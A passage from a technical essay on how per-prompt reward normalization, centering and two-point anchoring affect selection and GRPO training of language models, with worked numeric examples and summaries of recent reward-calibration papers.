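quality on A = 0.2 + 0.6 × (r − 0.00)/0.60 = r + 0.2

quality on B = 0.2 + 0.6 × (r − 0.55)/0.30 = 2r − 0.9.

These formulas recover all eight true qualities, and the developer keeps the four responses to A, with a mean of 0.8.

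Normalization can also make a correct scale wrong. If the raw rewards equal the qualities, selecting by raw reward gives a mean quality of 0.8. After centering, the best response to B has the highest score, 0.2, because it is compared with poor responses. The best response to A comes next with 0.1, and four responses tie at zero for the last two places. The expected mean quality falls to (0.5 + 0.9 + 2 × 0.55)/4 = 0.625.

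In another case, normalization works perfectly. Suppose the responses to A and B have the same qualities, but the judge scores every response to B too low by 0.3. Raw selection keeps only responses to A, while centering correctly keeps the best responses to both prompts. The table shows the expected mean quality of the kept set in all three cases.

| Selection by | Original example | Rewards equal quality | Equal qualities, B scored 0.3 too low |
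|---|---|---|---|
| Raw reward | 0.625 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Centered, standardized or percentile score | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.85 |
| Two anchors of known quality | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.85 |

Without outside information, the developer can't tell which case applies. In *Poolwise*, centering lowered the mean human rating of the kept set for all six main reward models, so the assumption of equal quality did more harm than good there. In *The Stability of Equated Test Scores*, Karon (1954) compared methods with and without an anchor test and found that anchors can also reduce chance error.

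### Does training need a common scale?

A defender of normalization can accept all of this and reply that reinforcement learning needs only sensible weights for the prompts, not a common scale of quality. GRPO compares each response with others to the same prompt, so it doesn't require a judgment about whether a proof is better than a poem.

This reply is right about offsets. A baseline that doesn't depend on the response it applies to leaves the average gradient unchanged, even if it is a poor estimate of the prompt's mean. Zeng and colleagues take advantage of this by using the baseline

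b = (1 − λ) × (mean reward of the prompt's other responses) + λ × (mean reward on the other prompts).

The best λ is approximately v/(v + s), where v is the sampling variance of a prompt's mean and s is the variance of the true means across prompts. If v is 0.05 and s is 0.10, λ is one third. If the other responses to the same prompt average 0.2 and the other prompts in the batch average 0.5, the response's baseline is then 0.3. This baseline would be a biased way to link the prompts, but it makes the gradient less noisy. In training runs with four responses per mathematics problem, it gave better results than the ordinary leave-one-out baseline.

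Borrowing information in this way is riskier in testing than in training, where an unusually hard prompt gets a poor baseline that only adds noise to its gradient. Kim, Livingston and Lewis (2011), in an abstract from NCME's collection, combined small samples with results from earlier equatings. This improved accuracy with 50 or fewer candidates on a form of ordinary difficulty, but it reduced accuracy on an unusually hard form, so candidates who took that form would have received the wrong scores.

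The reply is weaker for units, because they affect how training trades gains on one prompt against losses on another. Maximizing average quality therefore requires a common unit but not a common zero. Per-prompt normalization sets each prompt's unit by the spread of rewards among its current responses, which leads to the arcsine objective when rewards are right-or-wrong. The resulting weights on prompts need not reflect the value of a better answer.

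With graded rewards, the division can also magnify trivial differences. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) reports a diagnostic run in which training with centering alone eventually improved faster and reached a higher peak on validation prompts. A single run is limited evidence, but it suggests that the division can remove useful information contained in the raw unit.

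The reply also doesn't cover other uses of rewards in a training pipeline, such as filtering a pooled dataset or accepting every response above a threshold. Kolen illustrates the difference with scholarships. Equating can change who wins if scholarships go to the top 1% of the whole year's test takers, but not if they go to the top 1% at each sitting. A GRPO update resembles the competition within a sitting, while a pooled filter resembles the year-long one.

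### Anchored rewards in training

To use two-point anchoring in training, a developer would need two expert-graded reference responses for each prompt, and would have to check that the policy wasn't learning to exploit the anchored reward. For 10,000 prompts, grading the 20,000 references at five minutes each would take almost 1,700 hours. A deterministic reward source would need to score each reference only once. A noisy judge might need to score each one 16 times, for a total of 320,000 scores, as many as training uses in four passes over the prompts with eight responses per prompt in each pass.

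All this work would be wasted if the developer then used standard GRPO. Two-point anchoring multiplies a prompt's rewards by a positive number and adds a constant, and per-prompt normalization cancels both, so the advantages would be the same as with the raw rewards. If the developer only centers the rewards, the anchored unit is kept, and the best response gets an advantage of 0.1 on A and 0.2 on B, in proportion to the differences in quality. The anchored offset still cancels in the update, so it would be useful only for other decisions, such as filtering data or checking whether the policy's answers have become good enough.

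The attempts so far use anchors that take less work to build. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) turns an AI judge's verdict into a reward by averaging over different orders of the answer options and fitting two calibration parameters to about 100 labeled examples. The labels tie the reward to actual correctness, so a reward of 0.8 should mean an 80% chance of being right. Training a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model with this reward raised its score on the mathematics benchmark MATH500 by 4.65 points. A control run with random rewards ruled out the possibility that reinforcement learning with any reward would have helped. The gap between reward and actual correctness also stayed stable during training, an important check on an anchor.

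The calibration uses the same two parameters for every prompt, so it can't correct a judge that is too lenient on one prompt and too strict on another. On 1,758 problems that the starting model mostly failed, the calibrated reward still improved the policy, but less than an answer key did. Training used GRPO, which removes each prompt's offset, so the gain in accuracy doesn't show that the calibrated level helped.

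*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) adds anchors earlier, when training the reward model. An existing reward model and two AI judges score the candidate responses. Each judge's score is a weighted sum of six criteria, with instruction following and factual correctness weighted at a quarter each. The method subtracts the mean score over all candidates in the training data, then uses two thresholds to turn the results into coarse labels. Because the same mean is subtracted for every prompt, the labels keep differences between prompts that per-prompt centering would remove. They also keep any offsets in the outside scores, so if a judge scores essays too high, the labels for essays will be too high as well.
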